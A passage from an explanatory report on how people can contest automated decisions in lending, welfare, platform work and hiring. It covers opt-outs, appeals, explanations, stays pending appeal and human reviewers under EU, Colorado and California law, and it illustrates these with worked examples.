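The same steps apply to a lender's opt-out. Suppose 500 people apply for loans, in five groups of 100 whose risks of default are 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Applicants know roughly which group they belong to. The software measures each person's risk correctly, and the lender charges accordingly. People who opt out go to an underwriter who cannot tell the groups apart and charges them all for their average risk. Everyone starts by opting out, and then people switch to the software if they would pay less that way.

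| Round | Groups still opting out | Average risk among them | Groups that would pay less with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 6% | 2%, 4% |
| 2 | 6%, 8%, 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 3 | 8%, 10% | 9% | 8% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% | None |

If Ruth has a 4% risk but opts out because she distrusts the payroll data, the underwriter will charge her as a 10% risk. The lender can truthfully say that it doesn't penalize opting out and that the price reflects its best estimate of her risk.

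Unraveling is not always complete. Suppose that 20 people in every group refuse on principle, whatever it costs them. The people who opt out then end up being 20 from each of the three safest groups and everyone from the two riskiest, with an average risk of about 7.8%. The 8% group saves a little by opting out and the 10% group saves more, at the expense of the principled refusers in the safer groups.

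Peppet found signs of such resistance in a study of roughly 3,000 applicants to American colleges where submitting scores from the SAT, an admissions test, was optional. Women and African-American applicants were more likely to withhold reasonable scores, possibly because many regarded the test as unfair. It is also harder to infer anything from a refusal when people don't know what is in their own records. Ruth didn't know what the café had filed, so a sensible official could infer very little about her earnings from her refusal. An official who assumed she had seen the entry would draw the wrong conclusion.

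### Keeping the choice from counting against people

Legislators could forbid lenders to ask applicants for their scores. Peppet argues that such "don't ask" rules rarely work, because people with good scores will volunteer them. A "don't tell" rule would forbid people to volunteer their scores, but it would raise free speech objections in the United States. Organisations can also use other information as a substitute. Some American colleges promise to ignore applicants' finances, but they can still favour those who apply under binding early admission, who are less likely to need aid.

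Peppet thinks "don't use" rules are more likely to work. For example, an American judge must tell a jury not to hold a defendant's silence against them, and a 2008 law forbids health insurers to use genetic information to set premiums. Under such a rule, a lender could know that Ruth had opted out but would not be allowed to charge her more for it. But it is hard to check whether an underwriter has obeyed, especially if the underwriter can give another reason for the same price.

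If the lender hides the opt-out from the underwriter, it doesn't have to rely on the underwriter's restraint. But removing the word "opt-out" from the file doesn't hide the choice if the underwriter sees only people who opted out, so the lender would have to mix in other files. In the fourth round of the example, 100 people with a 10% risk have opted out, and the other 400 have an average risk of 5%. If the lender adds 100 files chosen at random from the 400, the average risk in the underwriter's pile falls to 7.5%. If it adds all 400, the average falls to 6% and the underwriter can infer nothing from seeing a file in the pile. The lender could keep the software's prices for the added applicants and use the underwriter's answers only to compare the two processes, which a careful lender should do anyway.

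This costs money. Adding 100 files doubles the underwriter's work. The lender also now undercharges the riskiest borrowers, so it may raise prices for everyone else, and more of the 8% group would opt out. For this kind of reason, Peppet expects people with good records to oppose restrictions on using information. The file must also not reveal the choice in other ways, such as through a missing score or a later date stamp.

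The opt-out in the example unravels because the underwriter cannot tell a 4% risk from a 10% risk and has to guess from the fact that someone opted out. Better evidence would deal with that cause, since an underwriter who can examine Ruth's payslips and rent payments has much less reason to guess. A weak second process therefore harms people both through its own mistakes and by making their refusal look like evidence about them.

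### Refusal in medical research and at airports

Medical research has long let people refuse without penalty. Under the Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human participants, researchers must tell people that taking part is voluntary and that they may stop at any time. People who refuse or stop must not lose any benefit they are otherwise entitled to. Researchers must also describe any other treatments that might help.

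The US health department's research regulations add a safeguard for prisoners, who might fear that refusing to take part would delay their release. A study can go ahead only if there is adequate assurance that parole boards will ignore whether a prisoner took part, and researchers must tell prisoners this in advance.

A patient who refuses a trial usually returns to the ordinary care that hospital staff already provide, and the researchers can recruit someone else. A lender that has automated all its decisions has no staff deciding applications who could take over Ruth's, and it cannot leave hers undecided. Copying the promise of no penalty into a loan notice would therefore not be enough unless the lender also offered a working alternative. Withdrawal has limits in research too, since federal guidance allows researchers to keep using data they collected before the person left.

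Airport security is closer to the research model, because officers checked identity documents by eye long before they had cameras. Under the Transportation Security Administration's stated policy in 2025, travellers at checkpoints with facial recognition could decline the photograph and have an officer check their identity without losing their place in the queue. The manual check takes little longer than facial recognition, and the airport needs it anyway for when a camera fails.

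Travellers still have to learn about the choice while they queue. In a 2020 review, the US Government Accountability Office found that the border agency's signs gave limited information about how to opt out of facial recognition and were not always posted. The Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, later collected travellers' accounts of security checkpoints. Many travellers said officers had not told them they could decline, and some described hostile reactions when they declined. People with bad experiences were probably more likely to submit accounts, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. But a traveller who sees an officer react badly to someone else may decide not to ask. A rule in force since December 2025 has also narrowed the choice at the border by allowing the agency to photograph all non-citizens who enter or leave the country.

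### What job seekers prefer

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested how much people value an opt-out compared with other protections. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant saw eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and chose which one they would rather be evaluated by. The systems differed in six randomly assigned features:

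- whether AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided, or only made suggestions to a human;
- whether it wrongly rejected about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants;
- whether applicants got a meaningful explanation;
- whether they could ask for a human evaluation from the start (the opt-out);
- whether a human would re-review a rejection (the appeal);
- whether the system had an independent bias audit.

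Because the features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one raised the probability that someone chose a system, averaged over the other features.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in probability of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
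| Human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Appeal available | 15.6 |
| Opt-out available | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 |

Participants valued an opt-out slightly less than an appeal and less than half as much as having a human decide. They valued it about the same whether or not the system already had a human decision-maker, which is surprising because people who already have one would seem to need an opt-out less.

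People did not value these protections more in systems that made more mistakes, as they should have if they wanted them only to correct mistakes. The value of the appeal, the opt-out and the audit changed by less than five percentage points between the lowest and highest error rates, and by less than three for the appeal and opt-out. Wang and colleagues say this is consistent with people valuing a procedure partly for its own sake, perhaps because it treats them with respect. They also acknowledge other explanations. Participants may have doubted that an appeal would work in a system that made so many errors, or assumed that an employer offering one had a better system than the stated error rate suggested. For the opt-out, nobody told them how accurate the human alternative was.

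The choices were hypothetical, participants could not reject both systems, and the sample does not represent all job seekers. The experiment also offered protections with no drawbacks, which real employers may not provide. An applicant who expects a recruiter to hold an opt-out against them, or to take a month longer, might value it far less than 12.9 points.

### The case against a right to a human decision

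Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that there is no good general justification for a right to a human decision. People choose the data and design the software, so almost every automated decision already involves humans. For the right to mean anything, a person must exercise judgement after the software has classified someone. Huq then asks what that extra judgement would achieve.

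Opting out in favor of a human decision may not improve accuracy. Huq cites evidence that machine learning often makes fewer errors than people on predictive tasks that both can do. One study of domestic violence cases estimated that using a model to decide whom to release could cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. Public pressure led Flint, Michigan, to stop using an effective model for finding dangerous water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer of them. If a model works badly, Huq would rather have the law push its owner to improve it than replace it with a person who makes more mistakes.

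Huq also does not accept that a human decision is necessarily more dignified. A welfare claimant may have to reveal her private troubles to a hurried official who dislikes her, and software would spare her that. People find many official decisions as baffling as an algorithm's, and another program may explain a model better than a caseworker could. If someone still wants a human to decide, Huq suspects that this is close to an aesthetic preference, and that today's children may not share it.

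The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for housing assistance failed because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the mistake. Huq accepts that people like Taylor have information the system lacks, but adding a human to every decision also allows humans to overturn correct ones. When the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, sentencing differences between judges increased sharply and in some places almost doubled. Huq calls procedure that makes outcomes worse "undue process", a term borrowed from another legal scholar.

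Whether this objection succeeds depends on which people get a human decision. Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong decisions they see but reverses 4% of the right ones. A caseworker who decides from scratch is wrong 7% of the time.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 50 |
| Reviewer re-examines all 1,000 decisions | 58 |
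| Caseworker decides for 100 typical people who opted out beforehand | 52 |
| Reviewer re-examines 100 decisions after objections, including 40 of the 50 wrong ones | 28 |

Reviewing every decision makes matters worse, as Huq warns, but reviewing only the ones people object to helps a great deal, because people who know a decision is wrong are more likely to object. People who opt out beforehand don't know what the software will decide, so they can't pick out the wrong decisions in the same way. On accuracy alone, Huq's argument is therefore stronger against opt-outs than against appeals. An opt-out can still reduce errors if the people who use it know their records cause trouble, for example because databases keep confusing them with someone of the same name.

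Huq also doubts that individual rights can correct the imbalance of power between people and the organisations that score them, because few people use such rights and those who do act separately. Huq would rely more on regular audits and on a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which must come from a model that meets industry standards, is not trained on flawed data, and respects privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports this view and suggests that the public may eventually demand decisions by AI.

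In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply that the flaws of human decision-makers do not show that machines would do better. They argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees, and in 2020 excluded ethical judgements from the decisions machines should make. Language models have since made that boundary less clear, because they can read a claimant's letter and respond to its arguments. The case for human decisions therefore depends less on what software cannot do and more on what people are owed.

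In the job-seeker experiment, participants valued a human decision about as much as a cut in wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, which suggests that their preference was more than aesthetic. Huq could answer that a strong preference is not yet a right. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have relied on moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support to win acceptance for them. On that account, public preference counts towards recognising a right but is not enough by itself.

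Other scholars would keep individual rights without requiring a human to make the initial decision. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside rules for whole systems. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that Article 22 has neither ensured accurate decisions nor protected dignity, and argues that the law should strengthen people's agency by other means.

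Huq's alternative would not have helped Ruth. A well-calibrated fraud model can classify nearly everyone correctly and still stop her payment when a café enters her wages under the wrong month. An audit might find nothing wrong with the model. To get her money back, Ruth needs someone to check the wage entry.

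## Appealing a decision and suspending its effect

To get the café's wage entry checked, Ruth needs the office's reasons, some evidence against them and a reviewer willing to examine it. If the office still refuses, she needs someone outside it to turn to. All of this takes time, and her rent is due in the meantime.

### A courier's appeal under Article 11

European law on platform work puts most of these steps into a single article. Suppose Marta delivers meals by bicycle in Estonia, one of the four countries that met the deadline for national legislation. The platform suspends her account because its software located her phone two kilometres from three customers' doors when she marked their meals as delivered. The location readings were wrong, and she had delivered all three meals.

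Article 11 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, covers decisions that an automated system takes or supports. The directive also requires a human to make any decision to suspend an account. If Article 11 covered only fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, a platform could defeat Marta's appeal by showing that an employee approved the suspension.

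The platform must give written reasons for a suspension, a refused payment or another decision of similar weight no later than the day it takes effect, so Marta may get them only when the app locks her out. She can also discuss the facts with the platform's designated contact person, who must have the competence, training and authority for the job. If that person can open the location log, one conversation may be enough to resolve the dispute.

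Article 11 does not list permissible grounds or oblige the platform to attach the log to its reasons. But other parts of the directive require platforms to tell workers which main parameters their systems use and on what grounds they suspend accounts, and give workers a right to take away the data their work generates. Marta might find in this data that her recorded position crossed the harbour in under a minute, which is impossible by bicycle. She could add photographs of the meals on the doorsteps. A representative may file the request for her where national law allows it.

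The reviewer then has to decide how much weight to give the original decision, which lawyers call the standard of review. A reviewer can decide the case afresh or ask only whether the first decision was reasonable on the information available at the time. Marta could win under the first standard and lose under the second, because suspending someone over three bad location readings may be reasonable even when it is wrong. Article 11 doesn't specify which standard to use. Appeal courts often defer to a trial judge's findings because the judge watched the witnesses testify. Software has no such advantage over a reviewer who has the same log and the photographs, which is a good reason for the reviewer to decide afresh and treat the software's finding as one piece of evidence.

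The platform must reply in writing within two weeks of receiving the request, and its reply must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated". A sentence citing a breach of the terms of service would surely fall short. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) describes a good appeal as a "credible second look", with impartial reconsideration, defined timelines, an explanation and a remedy. It draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them and treat people neutrally and with respect. Marta can also use a reasoned refusal to see what she would have to disprove in court.

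If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must rectify it without delay, and within two weeks "of the adoption of the decision" at the latest. Read literally, that deadline can pass before the platform's reply is due. If Marta takes three days to collect her photographs, the reply is due on day 17, but the platform had to correct the suspension by day 14. National courts may solve this by counting the two weeks from the decision on the review. A platform that cannot rectify a decision must offer adequate compensation. Reopening the account doesn't return two weeks of earnings, so Marta should claim those too, though the platform may answer that it has already rectified the decision and owes nothing more under Article 11. The platform must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.

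Not every bad decision infringes a right. If the same faulty readings had only moved Marta down the queue for Friday evening shifts, she could demand an explanation but might struggle to name a right the platform had infringed.

If the platform rejects her appeal, Marta can go outside it. Countries must give platform workers access to timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution, even after the contract has ended, and courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information. (Users of online platforms have separate outside dispute bodies.)

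### Couriers who count as businesses

Article 11 does not apply to "business users", a term the directive takes from a 2019 EU regulation on online marketplaces and similar services. The term covers people who use such a service to offer goods or services to consumers in the course of their trade or profession. A self-employed plumber who finds customers through an app easily fits that description. A self-employed courier might too, if the platform only connects couriers with customers and doesn't sell the delivery itself.

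The 2019 regulation created a complaint procedure for business users, but it required an answer within a reasonable time rather than within two weeks, and it exempted small companies. So a platform has a reason to classify Marta as a business. She could reply that the platform directs and controls her work. If it does, the directive presumes that she is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. A court could take months to decide this, and she needs to know within days which procedure to use.

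### Colorado's slower procedure

Colorado's SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers more areas than the directive. It applies to education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and public benefits, although many insurers and health providers are exempt from most of its duties because other rules cover them. The act requires that an automated output materially influence the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Adverse outcomes include refusals, terminations and some markedly worse prices or terms.

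Within 30 days after the decision, the deployer must send a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it, with instructions for getting more information and using the rights to correction and review. It must also keep records for at least three years, so evidence should still exist if a dispute takes a long time.

The act leaves much of the detail to rules. The draft in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) requires deployers to give specific reasons. Under its examples, a deployer could not simply cite "internal standards or policies", but could cite an applicant's credit score and length of employment. If the reasons rest on an inference about the person, the deployer must state the inference and the data behind it. If they rest on a score, it must disclose the score.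 The letter must also give the date the outcome takes effect, for example when a household will lose a subsidy for its energy bills. The deployer has 30 days to write, so the subsidy could stop before the letter arrives.

People may then ask the deployer to correct inaccurate personal data, but the act does not require the deployer to correct opinions, predictions or scores. A claimant in Ruth's position could get the month of her wages corrected while the old score stayed on her file. To change the decision she would need human review, which the deployer must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable". A lender might argue that reviewing a refusal of a $300 loan costs more than the loan would earn. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the draft rules list factors for judging what is commercially reasonable and presume in some cases that a review should take place.

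AFSA's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), a comment letter from a lenders' trade association, says the draft follows California's timetable. Deployers would have 45 days to answer a request. Because the notice can arrive 30 days after the decision, someone who asks for a review the day it arrives could wait 75 days from the decision for an answer, compared with 14 days for a European courier who asks on the first day.

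These details may have changed since August, because the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* scheduled a revised draft for September and a hearing for 26 October. The final rules are due before 1 January.

Even then, the court order against the attorney general may delay enforcement. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* explains that the AI company xAI sued over Colorado's earlier AI law in April 2026 and that the US Justice Department joined the case, arguing among other things that the law's disclosure duties compelled speech. xAI and the attorney general then agreed to the order. Mondaq says the order protects companies from enforcement of the earlier law, while Legal 500 says it also covers the replacement.

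According to Legal 500, xAI has 28 days after the final rules to ask for an injunction, and the order protects companies until 14 days after the court rules on that request. If Colorado adopted its rules on 31 December, xAI filed on the last permitted day and the court ruled at once, the protection would last until 11 February. The ruling would probably take longer. A tenant refused a review in January could not sue under the act either, but would keep older rights, such as those against discrimination.

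### The right to an explanation in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke benefits, so Ruth has a good claim to an explanation. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt, other laws may restrict the right, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

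Article 86 covers decisions in which a person took part, which is an advantage over Article 22 of the GDPR. But it sets no deadline and doesn't oblige the deployer to reconsider the decision. Its starting date is also disputable. It is in a different chapter from the high-risk duties that the EU postponed to December 2027, which suggests it has applied since August 2026, but a deployer could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply.

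| | Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Colorado SB 26-189 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | In writing by the day a serious decision takes effect | Within 30 days after the decision | On request, no fixed deadline |
| Review | On request | On request, if commercially reasonable | None |
| Reply to a request for review | Within two weeks | Within 45 days (draft rules) | None |
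| Remedy | Rectification or compensation | Corrected data, reconsideration | None |
| Decision suspended meanwhile | No | Sometimes, during data correction (draft rules) | No |

### What a person needs in order to contest

An explanation can satisfy the law and still be of little use in an appeal. In a 2025 case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet, the EU's Court of Justice suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, typically something like "with €5,000 more income, you would have got the loan".

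Counterfactuals are better suited to recourse, which aims at a better result next time, than to contestation, which needs evidence that this result was wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) point out that recourse and contestation need different facts. A rejected job applicant can get another internship, so a counterfactual about internships helps with recourse. A counterfactual about race doesn't help with recourse, but "if you had been white, you would have got an interview" may be sufficient grounds to demand a review.

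Both statements can be true of the same rejection, along with many others. The employer chooses which one to send and has an obvious reason to prefer the one about internships. Sending all of them isn't practical, because discrimination may appear only when several characteristics change together, as when a model would have accepted a white man but neither a white woman nor a Black man. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

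Counterfactuals are a roundabout way to find plain errors in the data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. If the bank told her the ratio she needed, she could see that she already met it. But the bank might instead tell her, also truthfully, that a larger deposit would have helped. It would be simpler to show her the record and ask whether it was correct.

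*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Suppose a lender wants to approve everyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold. The lender doesn't know the true probability, so it uses a model's estimate, based on recorded facts that may be wrong. A refusal is wrong by the lender's own standard if the true probability, given the true facts, is above the threshold.

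Common explanation methods don't reveal whether that is the case. One of them, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around the applicant's case. It might show that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances, which sounds absurd. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, if an explanation contradicts a correct intuition in this way, the model is inaccurate somewhere near her case. But the model may still have been right about her, and nearly every model is wrong somewhere. The same limit applies to counterfactuals and to Anchors, a method that looks for facts that are enough to determine the model's answer.

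Three kinds of evidence are more effective. The simplest is a wrong fact in the file. Suppose Ruth proves that she earned the wages in autumn, and the model clears her once the month is corrected. The office can then defend its decision only by casting doubt on its own model. To make this argument, Ruth needs to see the entry and have the model rerun.

A person can also bring evidence that the model didn't have. A student flagged by cheating-detection software can produce handwritten notes and early drafts, and Marta has her doorstep photographs. The software's conclusion may have been right given its data, but the reviewer now has more evidence. This kind of evidence is harder to weigh because no model has been trained on material like doorstep photographs, so the two sides may negotiate over what it proves.

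The remaining kind is disagreement between equally good models. Developers make arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers they start from, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one applicant. Suppose a lender trains 20 such models, of which 13 refuse her and 7 approve her. If she should have been approved, 13 of the 20 are wrong, and if she should have been refused, 7 are. Either way, a model picked at random had at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her:

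**chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share refusing, share approving)**

The smaller share can never exceed one half, so this figure alone cannot show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. It also describes the role of chance in which model the lender ended up with, not the probability that this particular refusal was a mistake. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn a decision. A 13 to 7 split seems to justify having a person review the file, but not approving the loan without that review.

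Huang and Grote argue that the GDPR already gives people some right to all three kinds of evidence, though courts have not confirmed this. They would also let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a caseworker to help choose them. Unlimited questions could expose other people's data or allow someone to reconstruct the model. With a fraud model, a claimant who was hiding wages could also keep asking until she found the largest amount that went undetected. The office could reduce that risk by running only corrections that the claimant can document. Ruth needs just one run, with the wages moved to the month on her payslip.

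### Who bears the loss while the appeal runs

Without a stay, Ruth goes without her payments because of the office's mistake until she wins in June. A stay keeps the payments coming during the appeal, but if she turns out to have been hiding wages, the office may never get the money back. The choice also affects how fast the appeal moves. An office has little reason to hurry once it has stopped paying, and a claimant who is still being paid and expects to lose has good reason to delay.

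A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, *H* the harm to a wrongly treated person that back pay does not repair, such as an eviction, and *U* the money the office pays to someone who loses and cannot recover. On average, a stay prevents more loss than it causes if:

**q × H > (1 − q) × U**

Suppose the benefit is €900 a month, appeals take three months, and the office recovers a third of what it pays to people who lose. Then *U* is €1,800. If three quarters of the appealed decisions are wrong, as among the café workers who appealed, a stay is worth having whenever the irreparable harm exceeds €600. If only a tenth are wrong, the harm must exceed €16,200. If the office decides appeals within half a month, *U* falls to €300, and the threshold when a tenth are wrong falls to €2,700. *H* falls as well, since fewer people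 lose their homes in two weeks than in three months. The office should not assume that *q* stays fixed, because an automatic stay gives people with hopeless cases a reason to appeal.

### Welfare and Medicaid in the United States

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution required a hearing before welfare payments ended. New York City had given recipients notice and let them object in writing beforehand, but they got a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. Under the ruling, recipients had to be able to appear in person, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they had one. The majority reasoned that a person cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on while waiting, which would also make it harder to fight the decision. It thought the city could limit the cost by holding hearings quickly.

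Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would seldom recover money from people who had none, and that if officials could no longer stop payments easily, they would investigate new applicants for longer before approving them. The second objection remains a serious argument against stays, because new applicants would wait longer and have no payments to continue in the meantime.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to extend the rule to Social Security disability benefits, even though appeals could take more than a year. It weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, how far extra procedure would reduce that risk, and the public cost. It noted that disability benefits did not depend on poverty and that the decisions relied largely on medical reports, which it considered fairly reliable. By the same reasoning, the case for a hearing before payments stop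 would be stronger if an agency replaced careful medical reports with an error-prone model.

Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, has made the *Goldberg* principle standard procedure. A state agency must normally send notice at least ten days before it ends or reduces someone's services. If the person asks for a hearing before the change takes effect, the services generally continue until the decision. The agency may stop them earlier if the hearing shows that the dispute is only about law or policy, not facts, and the agency tells the person so in writing.

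The agency can try to recover the cost of the continued services if the person loses the appeal. That discourages hopeless appeals, but it may also frighten a patient with a good case who could never repay several months of home care. An agency could reduce that fear by recovering money only from people who appealed dishonestly.

### An official who can order a hold

American tax law adds a discretionary form of stay. The National Taxpayer Advocate heads an office inside the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that helps people who have problems with the agency. Taxpayers can apply to this office if the way the IRS administers the law causes or threatens significant hardship. Such hardship includes an imminent adverse action, a delay of more than 30 days in resolving account problems, heavy professional fees, and irreparable injury.

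The Advocate can then issue a taxpayer assistance order, which may require the IRS to release property it has seized or to hold off collecting a debt. Apart from the Advocate, only the IRS commissioner and deputy commissioner can change or cancel the order, and they must give written reasons. The IRS's deadlines for acting pause while the application is pending, so the agency should not lose a valid claim by waiting.

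This arrangement directs help to the people who would suffer most, while the agency keeps collecting from everyone else. But a taxpayer has to know about it, apply, and persuade an office with many other cases. An official with similar powers over Ruth's benefits office could have ordered it to resume her payments when the eviction notice arrived in May. An automatic stay would have kept the payments going from March, probably before her landlord had any reason to send the notice.

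### When waiting is dangerous

Some decisions should take effect at once. If a customer reports that a courier assaulted her, a stay would let him keep delivering to people's homes while the platform investigated. But he may be innocent, perhaps because the software matched the complaint to the wrong account. The platform can address both risks by keeping him off deliveries but paying him his average earnings until it answers his appeal. Each day of delay then costs the platform money, so it has a reason to finish.

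Suspected fraud calls for more caution about money, but it doesn't rule out a stay. If a thief has taken over a claimant's identity, continued payments go to the thief and nobody will recover them. Medicaid rules let an agency shorten its notice from ten days to five when it has facts, verified through other sources if possible, that point to probable fraud. The patient can still ask for a hearing within those five days and keep the services. A benefits office could continue payments once the claimant has proved her identity in person, or pay her rent directly to the landlord and hold back the rest.

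Another compromise is to suspend the decision only while someone checks a disputed fact. According to the law firm Ogletree, Colorado's draft rules would do this where possible when a person asks to correct inaccurate data. This would suit an error like the café's, which an official could confirm with one telephone call, but it would not help someone the model has misjudged using accurate data.

Where none of these rules fits, a person can make a quick provisional decision before the full appeal. American judges deciding whether to grant a stay consider how likely the appeal is to succeed, whether the applicant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, how a stay would affect others and where the public interest lies. A caseworker could ask similar questions about Ruth's case within two days. Her payslips make success likely, an eviction would be hard to reverse, and three more payments would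 endanger nobody.

Stays do little for people who are applying for something new. Marta already had an account and Ruth already had a benefit, so suspending the decision would have let each of them keep what she had. A lender that suspended its refusal of a loan would have to either pay out the money or keep the applicant waiting. The best substitute is often to keep the opportunity open, such as by holding a flat for three days while a reviewer checks the rejected applicant's file.

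## The human reviewer's authority and independence

Ruth's appeal reaches a caseworker, Nadia, whose screen shows a fraud score of 87 and a button marked "uphold". If Nadia doesn't know how the score is calculated, she can't tell whether one misdated payroll entry could have produced it. If Ruth's payslips are still in the post room, she has nothing to compare the score with. She may also read the payslips and believe them, but find that only another department can restart the payment. The office could report any of these cases as a completed human review.

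### California's three-part test

The CPPA regulations, which bind businesses but not public bodies like Ruth's office, require a reviewer to be able to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and change the decision. Each of Nadia's difficulties would leave one of these conditions unmet.

The condition about other information matters most in a case like Ruth's, because a reviewer who looks only at the score can do little except agree with it. But the regulations don't clearly oblige a business to look for more information. If a lender's file contains only the data the software has already processed, a reviewer could study the whole file and never see the payslip that would have settled the question. The rules are stricter for a business that offers a human appeal instead of an opt-out. Its reviewer must consider whatever the person sends in, and may consult other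 sources.

The test sets no minimum time per case, doesn't bar reviewers from hearing appeals against decisions they approved themselves, and doesn't stop managers from rewarding agreement with the software. A reviewer could meet all three conditions on paper and still agree with the software every time.

A business has a strong reason to claim that its reviewers pass, because its software then falls outside the rules. An earlier CPPA draft would have made the rules harder to avoid, because it also covered software whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision. The agency narrowed the definition to concentrate on higher-risk uses without any human involvement, simplify compliance and align with other jurisdictions, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). It may revisit the definition.

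Other American laws use different tests. According to National Law Review, Connecticut's new employment law applies when technology is a "substantial factor" in a decision, while California's employment discrimination rules apply when the software facilitates one. A recruiter who reads every application but relies heavily on a ranking could therefore take the software outside California's privacy rules and still be answerable under the state's discrimination rules.

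### Suspensions under the Platform Work Directive

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that harms the worker as much. If Marta's platform follows this rule, someone looks at her case before the app locks her out, whereas an appeal in California begins after the lockout.

The directive doesn't describe the human reviewer, but it is more demanding about the staff who oversee the platform's automated decisions as a whole. They must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including the authority to override the system, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job. The platform must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate the effects of its automated decisions at least every two years. If the evaluation finds that decisions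 have infringed workers' rights, the platform has the same duty to prevent a repeat as it does after an appeal.

A platform might therefore have excellent evaluators and still let a shift manager approve suspensions from a list without opening the location logs. Marta could argue that a person who merely confirms the software's choice hasn't made a decision. European case law on automated decisions supports that reading, but couriers wouldn't have to sue to establish it if national legislators applied the same standard of competence and authority to whoever approves the suspension.

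### Corroboration under SB 947

California's SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal, and requires a human to corroborate any automated output that the employer primarily relies on. This gives a sceptical reviewer something close to a veto. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the employer may not use the output for the decision if the reviewer can't corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

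The weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, rather than with other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. *SB 947* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) describes a company whose cameras in delivery vans wrongly penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. Suppose such a company wants to dismiss a driver over six episodes of harsh braking. A supervisor who counts six episodes in the sensor log has arguably corroborated the output, but would learn about the other cars only by watching the recordings or asking the driver.

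The version of SB 947 before the committee in June 2026 required an independent investigation by a human reviewer, and it covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts. Later summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) replace "worker" with "employee" and no longer mention deactivation. Legislators also removed a right for workers to sue, leaving enforcement to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

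The final act helps with proof in enforcement cases. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must show either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer who kept no record of the corroboration would struggle to do so. But the civil penalty is only $500 per violation, which many employers could treat as a cost of doing business.

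| Rule | When the person acts | What the person must be able to do | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules, human involvement | Before the decision | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, change the decision | Time per case, pressure to agree |
| California privacy rules, human appeal | After the decision | The same, and consider the affected person's evidence | Whether the reviewer took part in the first decision |
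| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(5) | Before an account suspension or similar harm | Take the decision | Competence, evidence to examine |
| SB 947 | Before the employer uses the output to discipline or dismiss | Corroborate the output | Competence, independence, use of different data |

### The Uber case

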